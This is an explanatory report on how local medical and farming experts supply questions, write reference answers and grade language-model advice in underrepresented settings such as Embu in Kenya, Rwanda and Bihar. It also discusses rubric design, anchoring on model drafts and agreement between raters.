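# Local experts as the ground truth for evaluating AI advice in underrepresented settings

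## What local experts are asked to do in an evaluation of AI advice

A large language model is a computer program that first learns to continue a piece of writing from a very large body of text, and is then trained by its makers to answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Charities, companies and governments are also building the models into services that give medical and farming advice, often where there are few doctors and farm advisers. Much of the text the models learn from is in English and comes from rich countries. An *underrepresented setting* is a place, language or practice that gets little coverage in both this text and the usual tests of models.

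To judge AI advice in an underrepresented setting, an evaluator can ask *local experts*. These are people with training or long practice in medicine or farming who work where patients or farmers will use the advice. The evaluator then treats their answers or verdicts as the *ground truth*, the standard of what is correct. Experts make mistakes, so an answer treated as ground truth can still be bad advice.

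### When to plant beans in Embu

Embu County in Kenya runs from the wet slopes of Mount Kenya down to dry lowlands. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical farmer there who phones an AI service and asks in Swahili when to plant her beans. The paper draws on five trial services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In a typical one, software transcribes her question, translates it into English, fetches a weather forecast and looks up planting advice in a store of documents. A language model uses all this to write a reply, which the farmer hears in Swahili five to eight seconds after she asked.

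Her question has a textbook answer in CGIAR's *Water Limited Yields & Optimum Common Beans Sowing Time & Variety Recommendation*, a 2024 brief from an international network of agricultural research institutes. The brief reports simulated bean harvests for sixteen weekly sowing dates over 22 years of weather. Across Kenya, sowing between 9 and 30 March gave the highest yields. The brief ends with a note that this result is only general guidance, to be used together with local experts.

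The Kenya Meteorological Department's *Climate Outlook for the "Long Rains" (March-May) 2026 Season* (2026), dated 6 February, agreed with the textbook and put the start of Embu's rains in the second or third week of March. When it rained in February, Embu's director for agriculture, Patrick Njeru, asked farmers not to mistake the showers for the long rains (Waititu, 2026, *Farmers cautioned against early planting*). An officer of the national agricultural research organisation warned that anyone who sowed too soon would pay for seed and fertiliser twice. On 24 February, the department's *March-April-May 2026 Rainfall Season Onset Update* (2026) reported that the long rains had already reached Embu in the middle of the month. Njeru then told farmers to plant (Kenya News Agency, 2026).

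His earlier caution was reasonable. In October 2021, most farmers in the county's drier Mbeere area planted at the first rains, which turned out to be a false start. The Government of Kenya's drought bulletin, *Embu (Mbeere) County* (2021), recorded crops short of water soon after. Farmers also cannot know on the day rain falls whether the season has begun, because forecasters define onset as at least 20 mm of rain within three consecutive days, followed by no dry spell longer than seven days.

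The right answer also varies within the county. The long rains of 2023 brought 336 mm to one Embu site and 763 mm to another, according to the Kenya Meteorological Department's *Advisories for the October-December 2023 (OND 2023) Rainy Season* (2023). The same document recommends somewhat different bean varieties for the middle and lower zones and lists no beans for the upper zone. Collis and colleagues add three factors that a forecast leaves out: the previous crop on the plot, the fertiliser already in the soil, and the inputs that a farmer can find and afford.

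The right answer to a medical question also depends on place. A national guideline may recommend one drug while the dispensary stocks another, or the patient may not be able to afford either. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) point out in *AfriMed-QA* that a rash looks different on dark skin, that many African cancer patients first see a doctor at a later stage than patients in Western countries, and that treatment has to fit the medicines and equipment available. Asiedu (2025), in *AfriMed-QA*, adds that drug names and national screening advice also differ.

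Advice can be factually correct and still be unsuitable because farmers can't afford to follow it. *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, by Koo, Devare and King, describes ChatGPT's replies to researchers who asked how Nigerian cassava farmers should control weeds. The replies were "not technically inaccurate", but they were generic or called for products that smallholders might not be able to afford. Language errors can also spoil advice before the question reaches the model. In the Bihar trials, speech and translation software sometimes turned the Hindi word for mushrooms into "mosquitoes" and the word for paddy rice into "money", so the model received the wrong question.

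### Why the usual tests leave such questions out

Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of scoring the replies. Each question usually has a *reference answer* that experts have written or approved, and the evaluator compares the model's reply with it. MedQA, a well-known medical benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Many are *vignettes*, short descriptions of a case that end in a question.

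Each exam question needs one right option that holds for every candidate, so exam writers remove whatever would make the answer depend on the clinic or the season. The Embu question could not be written this way. Collis and colleagues found it hard to write farming questions in this form that were not trivial and still had a single correct answer regardless of context. Stored answers also become outdated. The Kenya Meteorological Department (2025) tells Embu farmers to read its seasonal onset dates together with its more accurate weekly updates, but a benchmark has no such updates. Translating an American exam into Swahili does not help much either, since the patient, the drugs and the hospital in the question remain American.

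AfriMed-QA was an early attempt at a remedy. Olatunji and colleagues gathered 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors, with more than 60 medical schools and 32 specialties behind them. They told the clinicians among the contributors to use African sources only and to leave out American exam material. The collection has three parts:

- 4,039 multiple-choice questions, nearly all from medical school professors
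- 1,236 questions that call for a short essay
- 10,000 consumer queries, for which a contributor read a brief scenario (a roommate has stomach pain and suspects an ulcer, say) and wrote down what they would ask a local doctor

The consumer queries are therefore simulated, which keeps patients' private details out of the data but means that none of the queries came from actual patients. The questions cover the continent unevenly. Half of all questions come from Nigeria, and Nigeria and Ghana together supply three quarters of the professors' multiple-choice questions.

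GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 88% on MedQA and 79% on the professors' questions, but eight of the 29 models with scores on both tests did slightly or clearly better on the African one. Questions that mentioned an African place were, if anything, easier for the models. The clinicians who rated GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers also rated how much each question called for African local expertise, and they gave more than the lowest mark in only 370 of 1,884 ratings. Medical students in Accra and Boston have to know mostly the same things. AfriMed-QA made a real gain by moving the exam to Africa, but exam-style questions still leave out practical problems such as whether a drug is in stock and whether the patient can pay the bus fare.

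### Who the experts are

People called "local experts" have very different training, so the group an evaluator picks determines much of what the evaluator can learn.

Community health workers give basic care and referrals where doctors are scarce. Their training often lasts only weeks or months, though Nigeria's community health extension workers have a three-year diploma. They know which questions people ask and in what words, and whether a family is likely to travel to a clinic. They are not well suited to check the dose of a drug they never handle. Nurses usually train for three or four years and run many rural clinics with no doctor on site. They can tell whether a plan would work with such a clinic's staff and supplies, but are less sure of an unusual diagnosis.

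General practitioners have a full medical degree and can judge diagnosis and treatment across most everyday problems. Specialists have years of further training in one field and catch errors that a generalist would miss. Both may work in city hospitals, and a specialist with a scanner on site may approve advice that no village patient could follow. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) tested models for Nigerian mothers and had two licensed Nigerian physicians rate the replies to 200 questions. Physicians can spot a wrong vaccine interval, but it is harder for them to judge whether a mother with little schooling would understand the reply.

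*Extension workers* advise farmers on behalf of a government, charity or firm. They see many plots, and they know local prices and what the nearest shop sells. They are also overstretched. *Invest in agriculture extension services for overall growth* (Kanyadudi, 2024) reports that Kenya has one extension worker for every 1,093 farm households, against a recommended one for every 400. The Standard's *Making agriculture 'cool' again* puts the Kenyan figure at one for every 1,500 farmers. Nigeria has one for every 6,466 farm families, according to Trust Radio's *1 extension worker for 6,466 farmers worrisome*. With so many farms to cover, an extension worker cannot know most of those in the district at first hand, and grading a chatbot takes time away from farmers. Extension workers also pass on official messages. Njeru's two pieces of advice in February followed the two forecasts, so an evaluator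 who had asked him would have learned mostly what the forecasters thought.

Research agronomists compare crop varieties, fertiliser rates and pesticides in controlled field trials, so they can judge whether a recommended dose is safe or a variety resists a disease. Extension workers, or farmers themselves, are better placed to judge what a farmer with half an acre and no credit will do with the recommendation.

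Patients and farmers are not experts in the sense used here, but only they can judge some matters. Olatunji and colleagues had ordinary consumers rate answers for relevance, helpfulness and fit with the African context, and deliberately did not ask them about correctness. On a five-point scale, the models' average scores ranged from 3.9 to 4.5 for relevance and from 1.2 to 1.9 for local fit. Part of that gap may exist only because some questions, such as one about ulcers and spicy food, need little local detail. In India, Hamna, Lalani and colleagues (2025) went further in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* and let community members help decide what to test and how to score it.

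### Supplying questions, writing answers, grading

In an evaluation, an expert can supply the questions, write the reference answers, or grade the models' replies. Collis and colleagues asked agronomists in Kenya and India to do all three. The agronomists chose questions, and the team added common ones from the 28,896 that users had asked the trial services. The agronomists also wrote reference answers, which resulted in a set of 114 questions with answers. Agronomists then graded the replies of several models, and the team treated these grades as the ground truth.

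Writing questions, writing reference answers and grading responses should be treated as separate jobs, because mistakes in each affect the evaluation differently. If the questions are unlike those that farmers ask, a model can score well and still be useless in the field. A faulty reference answer penalises every model that gets the question right. Lax grading hides differences between models. This may have happened in the study by Collis and colleagues, where the agronomists rated all the models very highly, with no statistically significant difference between them, but the models may also have been equally good. Collis and colleagues concluded that finer distinctions would need more precise questions and measures.

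An expert who grades answers is a *rater*, and a group of raters is a *panel*. Raters work from a *rubric*, a list of criteria. The agronomists' rubric covered factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility. If several raters score the same answers independently, the evaluator can measure *inter-rater agreement*, or how closely their scores match. One common measure for two raters is *weighted kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and counts large differences more heavily than small ones. *Adjudication* means settling a disagreement by discussion or by calling in another expert. Because experts' time is scarce, evaluators also use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores answers in a rater's place. Comparisons of models with clinicians in Rwanda and Kenya rely mainly on grading.

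### Three meanings of "correct"

A rater who marks an answer "correct" may mean that it agrees with the guideline, that it agrees with good local practice, or that it would lead to a good outcome. Often all three are true, but not always. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug that the clinic's dispensary has not had for a month. An answer that recommends the drug agrees with the guideline but is poor by local practice, because a good nurse there would give a substitute or refer the patient. Only following up patients can show which course leaves them better off.

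The rubric should define "correct" for raters. Clinicians who rated answers for AfriMed-QA had to decide whether an answer was "correct and consistent with scientific consensus", which is close to asking whether it agrees with a guideline. A nurse who judged the same answers by what her clinic can do would score some of them lower. The difference in scores would look like a disagreement about medicine, even though the raters had answered different questions.

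Embu shows how far the meanings can diverge over time. If a model had told the farmer shortly before 24 February to wait until mid-March, its advice would have agreed with the official forecast and with the county's agriculture director. A few days later, the same advice would have agreed with neither. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the United States government funds, reported in its *East Africa Seasonal Monitor* (23 April 2026) that some farmers in the region had planted late because they feared a false start, and that planting late could reduce the harvest. Early sowing also had hazards, including very heavy rain in March. Only harvests from comparable Embu plots, some sown in February and some in March, would show which advice was better.

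A model can also *abstain*, which means declining to answer or stating that there is no sound basis for an answer. For a few days in February, that might have been the most honest reply available. But a service that abstains too often is useless, so evaluators report *coverage*, the share of questions that the model answers. They also check *calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The evaluator still has to decide whether to judge correctness by the guideline, local practice or the harvest.

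## Collecting questions and reference answers from the field

### Spoken cases from Rwanda

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues recruited 101 of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers, from four districts, to supply questions for a test of language models. At one-day workshops in December 2024, trainers taught the workers to describe a case in a fixed order called SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation). A worker might report that a two-year-old girl weighing ten kilos has had a fever since last night (situation) and finished a course of malaria tablets a month ago (background). The worker suspects malaria again, although the rapid test is negative (assessment), and has told the mother to keep the child drinking (recommendation). The description ends with a question for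 a clinician, such as whether to send the girl to the health centre.

The trainers deliberately did not teach the health workers to write prompts that suit a language model. Rutunda and colleagues wanted to find out how well models serve health workers, and training the workers to adapt their questions to the models would have distorted the results.

Over the next three weeks, the workers recorded their vignettes in Kinyarwanda, the national language, using a phone app. The target was 60 each, and together they sent in 7,143. They were asked to record in a quiet place, stay within the areas of work that the government assigns to them, and include all essentials, such as the patient's age and sex and the name of the disease or problem. Naming the disease is a lot to ask, since a worker who can already do so has less need of a clinician.

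Six nurses then listened to each recording while reading a machine transcript. They rejected a vignette if it did not follow SBAR, if it gave a clinician too little information, or if the recording was incomplete or inaudible. They rejected 1,534 vignettes, a little over a fifth, and sorted the other 5,609 by topic. There were 1,133 questions about malaria and 72 about gender-based violence.

Eight linguists corrected the transcripts against the audio, and two supervisors rechecked a random tenth of each linguist's work. The linguists checked the English translations in the same way, but the team changed its translation software partway through. The first tool, made by a Rwandan company, drafted 2,784 translations, and the linguists left 586 of them (21%) unedited. GPT-4o drafted the rest, and the linguists left 96% of those unedited. Rutunda and colleagues infer that GPT-4o's drafts were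 much better. They probably were, but the linguists may also have missed more of its errors, because a fluent mistranslation is harder to spot than a clumsy one. Only a blind check of both tools' output would distinguish the two explanations.

Finally, 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses answered the questions. They received each vignette as audio and text, and had to restate the question in their own words before answering, which makes misreading it less likely. They stopped soon after reaching a target of 5,000, so the final set has 5,422 answered questions.

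Rutunda and colleagues used these answers to represent the advice a health worker might get from a clinician by phone, not as the ground truth. A separate panel graded them alongside the models' answers. The panel scored every model above the clinicians, whose short replies often left out important information. An evaluator who had used the clinicians' replies as reference answers would have penalised the models for including information the clinicians had omitted.

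### What screening removes

The nurses did not have to record why they rejected a vignette, so it is unknown how many of the 1,534 rejected vignettes were bad recordings and how many were vague. The difference matters because a working advice service will receive many questions that give a clinician too little information, even though they make poor exam questions. A health worker with a feverish child in front of her may well just ask what to give for fever.

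The clinicians also rated each question they answered on relevance, clarity, completeness and whether it could lead to practical steps. Nine in ten questions scored at least 3 out of 5 on all four criteria. But these questions came after a training workshop and the nurses' screening, so the ratings are weak evidence of what untrained workers would send.

For *KrishokChat*, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) collected 1,000 questions in Bengali from farmers in Bangladesh. Interviewers gathered 300 by asking smallholders in two districts what they would otherwise have asked an extension worker. The others came from Facebook groups and a question-and-answer website. The questions were short and colloquial, and many left out details. Reza and colleagues also built a much larger set of tidy questions from government manuals. They describe the problem of transferring a model's performance from these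 questions to farmers' own language as largely unsolved.

Evaluators can lose the same kind of question by requiring annotators to agree. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) describes another Bengali test, which measures whether software finds the right document for a farming question. It began with 1,000 questions, 400 of them adapted from farmers' questions. The researchers withheld 100 questions because annotators agreed too little about them, and all 100 were among those 400. They kept all 600 questions that weren't adapted from farmers' questions, including 200 about safety in formal, precise language.

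Screening is still necessary because nobody can grade a reply to an inaudible recording. But the evaluator can have screeners record the reason for each rejection and keep the vague questions as a separate test of whether a model identifies the missing information.

### Three other designs

Hamna and colleagues began Samiksha, their Indian method, by interviewing five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. They had planned to collect sample questions with model answers, but the organisations had little time, so the interviews became open conversations about what people ask and what a good reply is like. The researchers used their notes to draw up eight topics with example questions. Fifteen paid data workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions that they would put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Many are as much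 about families as about medicine. In one, older women at home say that a baby should be breastfed straight after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevent it, and the writer asks what to do.

Hamna and colleagues acknowledge several of the method's weak points. The example questions steered the writers, so one about snakebite led to several about rat bites. The questions they wrote also tended to be less urgent than those people ask in practice. The writers were 19 to 36 years old and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had a university education, so they can only partly speak for the poor and rural communities that many of the organisations serve.

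The team had 260 real questions from the logs of a working chatbot, which the data workers translated into all three languages, but it excluded them from the evaluation. Many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone, and some, such as "how to take the shadow pill", were hard for a non-expert to translate. The evaluation in India, like the one in Rwanda, therefore left out incomplete questions.

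Samiksha has no reference answers. Good ones would have taken a lot of expert time, and Hamna and colleagues thought that most of the questions had no single correct answer. Data workers scored the models' replies directly, using a rubric based on the interviews, and the team compared their scores with those of LLM judges. The drawback is that a rater with no medical training and no reference answer has to judge accuracy by general impression, which the data workers said was difficult.

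Digital Green, a non-profit that runs the farming chatbot Farmer.Chat, starts with questions farmers have already asked. According to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), software first groups similar questions so that experts can begin with the 20% of question types that make up 70% of the traffic. Unusual questions and low-confidence replies from the model also get priority. Four experts with five to ten years' experience in farm advice then read the model's replies, mark what is wrong or missing, and write a corrected "golden answer" with local details such as the pesticides approved in Bihar. Singh and colleagues used 11,966 golden answers, most to train models and 1,197 to test them.

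A golden answer is too long to compare with a reply all at once, so a language model splits it into "golden facts". Each is a single instruction with the dose, timing or method a farmer needs to follow it. The software merges facts that differ only in wording and sends serious contradictions back to an expert. The 11,966 answers yielded 110,723 facts, about nine each. The evaluator can then count matches. *Recall* is the share of the expert's facts that appear in the tested model's reply, and *precision* is the share of the model's facts that appear in the expert's answer. If the expert gives ten facts and the model gives eight, four of which match, recall is 40% and precision is 50%. Precision falls when the model includes a true and useful fact that the expert left out.

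Agronomists wrote the reference answers themselves for the 114 questions of the AIEP Initiative, the project behind the trial services in Kenya and Bihar. This is slower than correcting drafts. Collis and colleagues also had agronomists help write multiple-choice questions, which are much easier to score but less like what farmers ask. They have not published the set, because questions posted online can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce memorized answers.

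### When the question leaves out what the answer depends on

The right answer to the Embu farmer's question about when to plant beans changed between early February 2026 and the end of the month. If the question has no date, two good agronomists can give different answers, and a model can lose marks for matching the one that wasn't used as the reference.

The simplest remedy is to write the missing facts into the question. Another is to accept more than one answer, as Digital Green's reviewers do where, for example, both an organic and a chemical treatment would work. Neither remedy fully solves the problem. Singh and colleagues compared one of their models with the golden facts topic by topic, and its combined score for recall and precision averaged 61% on irrigation but only 45% on harvest timing. They attribute the low score to the weather, the crop variety and the market, which all affect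 when to harvest and are hard to capture in a fixed list of facts.

The evaluator can also leave the gap in the question and grade how the model handles it. The organisations that Hamna and colleagues interviewed said that a good reply should begin by trying to get the missing details. Reza and colleagues test this by including incomplete questions in their set, for which the right response is to ask for the one missing detail, out of six kinds, that would help most. However, they generated these questions themselves rather than collecting them from farmers, so a model could do well on them and still struggle with incomplete questions from real farmers.

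Longer exchanges are harder to grade because there are many sensible ways to conduct a consultation. *AgriGym* (2026), which tests AI agents in farming consultations, therefore does not treat any one expert's sequence of steps as the only correct one. To check the scoring, an agricultural expert read 20 high-scoring consultations and found 17 fully reasonable and three reasonable with minor flaws. This suggests the high scores were deserved, but it cannot show whether some good consultations received low scores.

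Rutunda and colleagues tested single questions with single answers, which they acknowledge does not reflect the full complexity of daily practice. A thorough evaluation would include both complete and incomplete questions and report the results separately, because a model can answer complete questions about malaria well and still fail to request a missing detail, such as the child's age.

### When experts edit a draft

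Four people could not easily have written almost 12,000 answers from scratch, but correcting a model's drafts, at roughly 3,000 each, was feasible. The danger is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An agronomist who would have told a farmer to pull up the diseased plants may read a sensible draft about fungicide and correct only the dose. The golden answer then contains the model's choice of treatment with an expert's approval, and similar models will score well for making the same choice.

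*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers anchored on a language model's suggestions when labelling ambiguous material, but leaves open whether experts would be less influenced.

Research on medical notes suggests that experts are fairly good at removing errors from a draft but less good at noticing gaps. A review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, *For the record*, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors deleted the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. The drafts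 also contained six omissions. But when the same doctors wrote the notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, so the draft is not always the cause of a gap.

The obvious remedy is to have experts record their own judgment before they see the model's. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling short texts in several languages, annotators see the model's label only after they have chosen their own. Similarly, an agronomist could list the main points an answer must contain before opening the draft. The evaluator could also have experts answer a random sample of questions from scratch. If the edited answers resemble the model's drafts much more closely than those written from scratch do, anchoring is a likely cause.

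### When every model does well

The AIEP agronomists may have given every model high marks because the models were equally good, or because the questions did not test what farmers need. A survey of more than 800 farmers who had used the trial services gives some support to the second explanation. Most were satisfied, but the main reason farmers gave for not recommending a service was that its information was incomplete or not relevant to them. Half of those who had not acted on the advice said they could not get or afford the inputs. A question with one correct answer for every farmer leaves out these difficulties. The comparison is loose because the farmers used whole services, with speech recognition and translation, while the agronomists graded only English text.

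Including some answers that are known to be bad, such as ones with a wrong dose, can help show whether a test is too easy. If these also get high marks, the problem is with the questions, the rubric or the raters.

Finer scoring can also help. Singh and colleagues used golden facts to score models before any training on farming data, and recall ranged from 13% for Llama 3 8B, a small model, to 42% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This method gives short answers low scores even when they are accurate. Llama 3 8B stated very few facts, but 94% of them matched the experts'. Raters can also compare two replies side by side and choose the better one, since people can often see a difference between two answers they would both score 5 out of 5. Digital Green's agronomists did this without knowing which model had written which reply, and preferred a specially trained model to the original in 203 of 308 comparisons.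 They could not declare a tie, which may have exaggerated the gap.

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong would separate the models well, but the evaluator also needs a representative sample to measure how often a service gives good advice in ordinary use.

### Getting experts to say what they know

To write harder and more realistic questions, experts have to explain what makes a case difficult, and they are often poor at this. After years of practice, they do much of their work automatically and leave those parts out when they describe it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the neck that opens the airway. The researchers compared the lessons with a full list of steps that drew on interviews with three more surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the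 clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, prompting raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%, which still left out about a third. The study covered only three teachers and one procedure, so it is limited evidence about experts in general.

The *critical decision method* is an interview technique for bringing out this kind of knowledge. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* traces it to 1988, when Klein and two colleagues developed it in a project with fire commanders. Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, used it with ten infectious-disease specialists in Utah. The interviewer took each specialist through one real case four times:

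1. The specialist chose a recent, difficult case and told it from beginning to end.
2. Together they set out a timeline, marked the main events and noted what the specialist was trying to achieve at each.
3. The interviewer returned to these points for more detail, for instance about gut feelings and where they came from.
4. The interviewer changed the facts and asked what the specialist would have done if, say, the patient had caught a different germ.

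The specialists described deliberately withholding antibiotics to see whether the patient improved. A reference answer that names only a drug and a dose would leave this out. The fourth step is probably the most useful for someone writing test questions, because if changing a detail alters the expert's answer, the question has to state that detail.

Klein designed the critical decision method for unusual events, but most questions from farmers and health workers are about ordinary ones. *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia* uses a variant that asks the doctor about a recent, routine case, which suits field questions better. Experts can also *think aloud*, saying what goes through their minds while they work on a case. This relies less on memory but is awkward with a patient in the room, so the evaluator may have to use records of a real case. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health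 services research*, a systematic review, found 36 studies that used the critical decision method and four that used think-aloud exercises. Both methods take much more time than asking an expert to write down a question, so they make most sense for a few common or risky types of question.

### One farming question, worked through

A rice farmer in Bihar might ask, "How much urea should I put on my rice?" For this nitrogen fertiliser, Singh and colleagues' sample answer is 120 kg per hectare, applied to moist soil in two doses, 21 and 45 days after the farmer moves the seedlings to the field. A rater could easily check a model's reply against this. But the farmer hasn't said when they moved the seedlings or how big the field is, so nobody can tell them what to do today.

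To find out which details a question is missing, the evaluator could ask an extension worker about the last farmer who asked it and what would have changed the advice. The extension worker might mention the date of transplanting, the size of the field, any fertiliser already applied, and whether the soil was moist. The question then becomes: "I transplanted my rice three weeks ago on half an acre near Patna. The soil is moist and I have not used any nitrogen fertiliser yet. How much urea should I put on today?"

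Half an acre is about 0.2 hectares. The first dose is 60 kg per hectare, so the farmer needs about 12 kg. Raters could grade replies by these points:

- A good reply recommends about 12 kg now and the same amount again in three and a half weeks. The agronomist sets the acceptable range in advance.
- A reply that only repeats the rule of 120 kg per hectare in two doses gets part of the marks, because it leaves the farmer to do the sum.
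- A reply that puts the whole 24 kg on at once fails. So does one that recommends 120 kg for this field, which is ten times the amount for a single dose.

A second agronomist should then answer the new question without seeing the first one's answer. If she wants to know the rice variety before answering, the question may need that detail too. The farmer's original question is worth keeping as a separate test, in which a good reply asks when the farmer transplanted and how big the field is.

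The answer also needs a review date. Singh and colleagues warn that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance to pesticides change every one to three years.

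## How experts grade an answer

Raters can record their judgement of an answer in several formats, and each hides different mistakes. For example, the rice farmer in Bihar should put about 12 kg of urea on the field today and the same amount later. A model might reply, in clear and friendly Hindi, that the farmer should spread all 24 kg evenly over the field today.

### Five-point scales

With a five-point scale, the rater scores one answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on each of several criteria, and the evaluator averages the scores. The urea reply might get 5 for clarity, 5 for relevance, 4 for local fit and 2 for accuracy. Anyone who looked only at its average of 4 would take it for good advice.

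Raters also differ over what the numbers mean. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded health answers from language models. Five-point scales were the most common, used in 24 studies, and most panels had five members or fewer. In some studies, raters struggled to tell neighbouring scores apart. Five studies did not define their criteria, and "usefulness" meant relevance in one study and completeness or clarity in another. Yang and colleagues recommend describing each score in words, with an example answer, and letting raters practise before they start.

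### A choice between two answers

When raters choose between two answers side by side, the result is the share of comparisons each model wins. Choosing is easier than scoring because the rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means. However, the winning answer can still be bad. The urea reply is more specific than one that tells the farmer to follow local recommendations, so it might well win unless the rater checks the arithmetic.

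A single choice also doesn't show why an answer won. When Digital Green's four agronomists compared replies in pairs, they had to weigh correctness, completeness, specificity, relevance and clarity in one decision. Each agronomist also judged a different set of questions, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody could check whether two of them would have picked the same reply.

### Yes/no rubrics for each case

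A rubric can also be a list of yes/no criteria for one particular question. Experts write the criteria in advance, so the grader only has to decide whether an answer meets each one. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, report that it has 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

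Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, and a language model marks it as met or not met. The score for an answer is:

points for all the criteria it meets ÷ total of the positive points available

For the urea question, an agronomist might give 8 points for recommending about 12 kg today, 5 for the size and date of the second dose, and 2 for advice to spread it evenly, and might deduct 10 for recommending more than 20 kg at once. The positive points add up to 15, and none are for friendliness. The 24 kg reply earns 2 points and loses 10, so it scores −8/15, or about −0.53.

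The weight of each criterion determines how much a dangerous error lowers the score. Zheng and colleagues built a set of 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 equally weighted criteria each, so recommending a dangerous dose may lower the score no more than omitting a reminder. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, an answer loses five points for failing one of the safety criteria and one point for failing a formatting criterion. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the strictest rule in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, giving an answer no points if it contains a serious safety error.

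Rubrics of this kind typically err by marking down a correct answer that omits something the author listed. Zheng and colleagues had doctors from leading hospitals answer 285 of the cases, and other doctors graded the answers. On average, the answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria. The doctors probably left out a lot that mattered, and the lists probably also contain a lot that a busy doctor can reasonably leave out.

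Some of Zhao and colleagues' criteria required the answer to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the question did not ask for one. The ten models earned only about 17% of the points for these criteria, and an answer based on an equivalent international guideline may have received none. In an underrepresented setting, requiring the local guideline makes sense when the local advice is different, but otherwise it mostly tests whether the model knows the document's name.

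In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, and the researchers confirmed that each rubric scored the answers clinicians preferred above those they had rejected. A rubric that fails this check doesn't capture why the clinician preferred one answer to another.

### Checking single facts

Digital Green's golden-fact method, DG-EVAL, measures recall and precision and also counts contradictions with the expert's answer, such as a different dose, a "do" where the expert wrote "don't", or a chemical treatment that conflicts with an organic one. The urea reply would count as a contradiction. Singh and colleagues treat a dose as a severe error if it is more than twice the recommended one, so 24 kg in place of 12 kg, which is exactly double, would not count as severe.

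Graders need to count contradictions separately because precision treats all unmatched facts alike, so a wrong pesticide dose lowers it no more than a harmless extra tip. In 200 pesticide questions, Singh and colleagues found contradictions in 3.2% of cases with untrained models and 1.4% with models trained on experts' facts, whose output a second model had rewritten for farmers. The difference is only three or four cases, too few to show that the training made the advice safer. The method also depends on what the expert thought to mention. If the reference answer does not discuss mixing two pesticides, a dangerous suggestion to mix them will not count as a contradiction.

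The choice of reference facts can change whether a model appears to improve. Singh and colleagues also scored one model, GPT-4o Mini, with FActScore, an older method that checks facts against Wikipedia. After the model was trained on the experts' facts, its score fell from 0.72 to 0.68 on FActScore but rose from 37% to 52% on DG-EVAL's combined measure of recall and precision. Wikipedia has little on fertiliser timing in Bihar, which may explain the fall. But the training and test answers came from the same four experts, so the rise is partly due to the model learning to answer as they do.

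### Whole answers or single sentences

Raters can grade an answer as a whole or sentence by sentence. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 100 questions from users of a health app, each with an answer from a doctor, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians graded the 300 answers on correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks, with three physicians on each answer. Each physician graded half of their answers as a whole and half by sentence, using up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

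Whether experts agreed more when grading whole answers or single sentences depended on the criterion. Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with a form of kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 with whole answers to about 0.9 with single sentences, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. This makes sense because a false claim usually sits in one sentence, while a sentence about diet may look irrelevant until the rater reads the rest of the answer. Agreement about risks was low either way, probably because missing warnings are hard to spot.

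Grading by sentence took nearly eight minutes per answer, against four for whole answers. Grading only three sentences cut the time to about four minutes and gave similar results. This is sensible for comparing models on average, but not for safety checks, since a wrong dose may be in a sentence that nobody graded. Bologna and colleagues also warn that raters can miss an error that arises only when two sentences are read together.

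### The scores in Rwanda and Kenya

The two fullest comparisons of models with local clinicians used five-point scales to grade whole answers. In Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues had six senior doctors grade answers to 506 questions from community health workers. Each question had one answer from a general practitioner or nurse and one from each of five models. The doctors scored the answers on eleven criteria. Nine came from a framework Google had developed for its own medical model, and local advisers added or adapted the other two, which cover local context and demographic bias.

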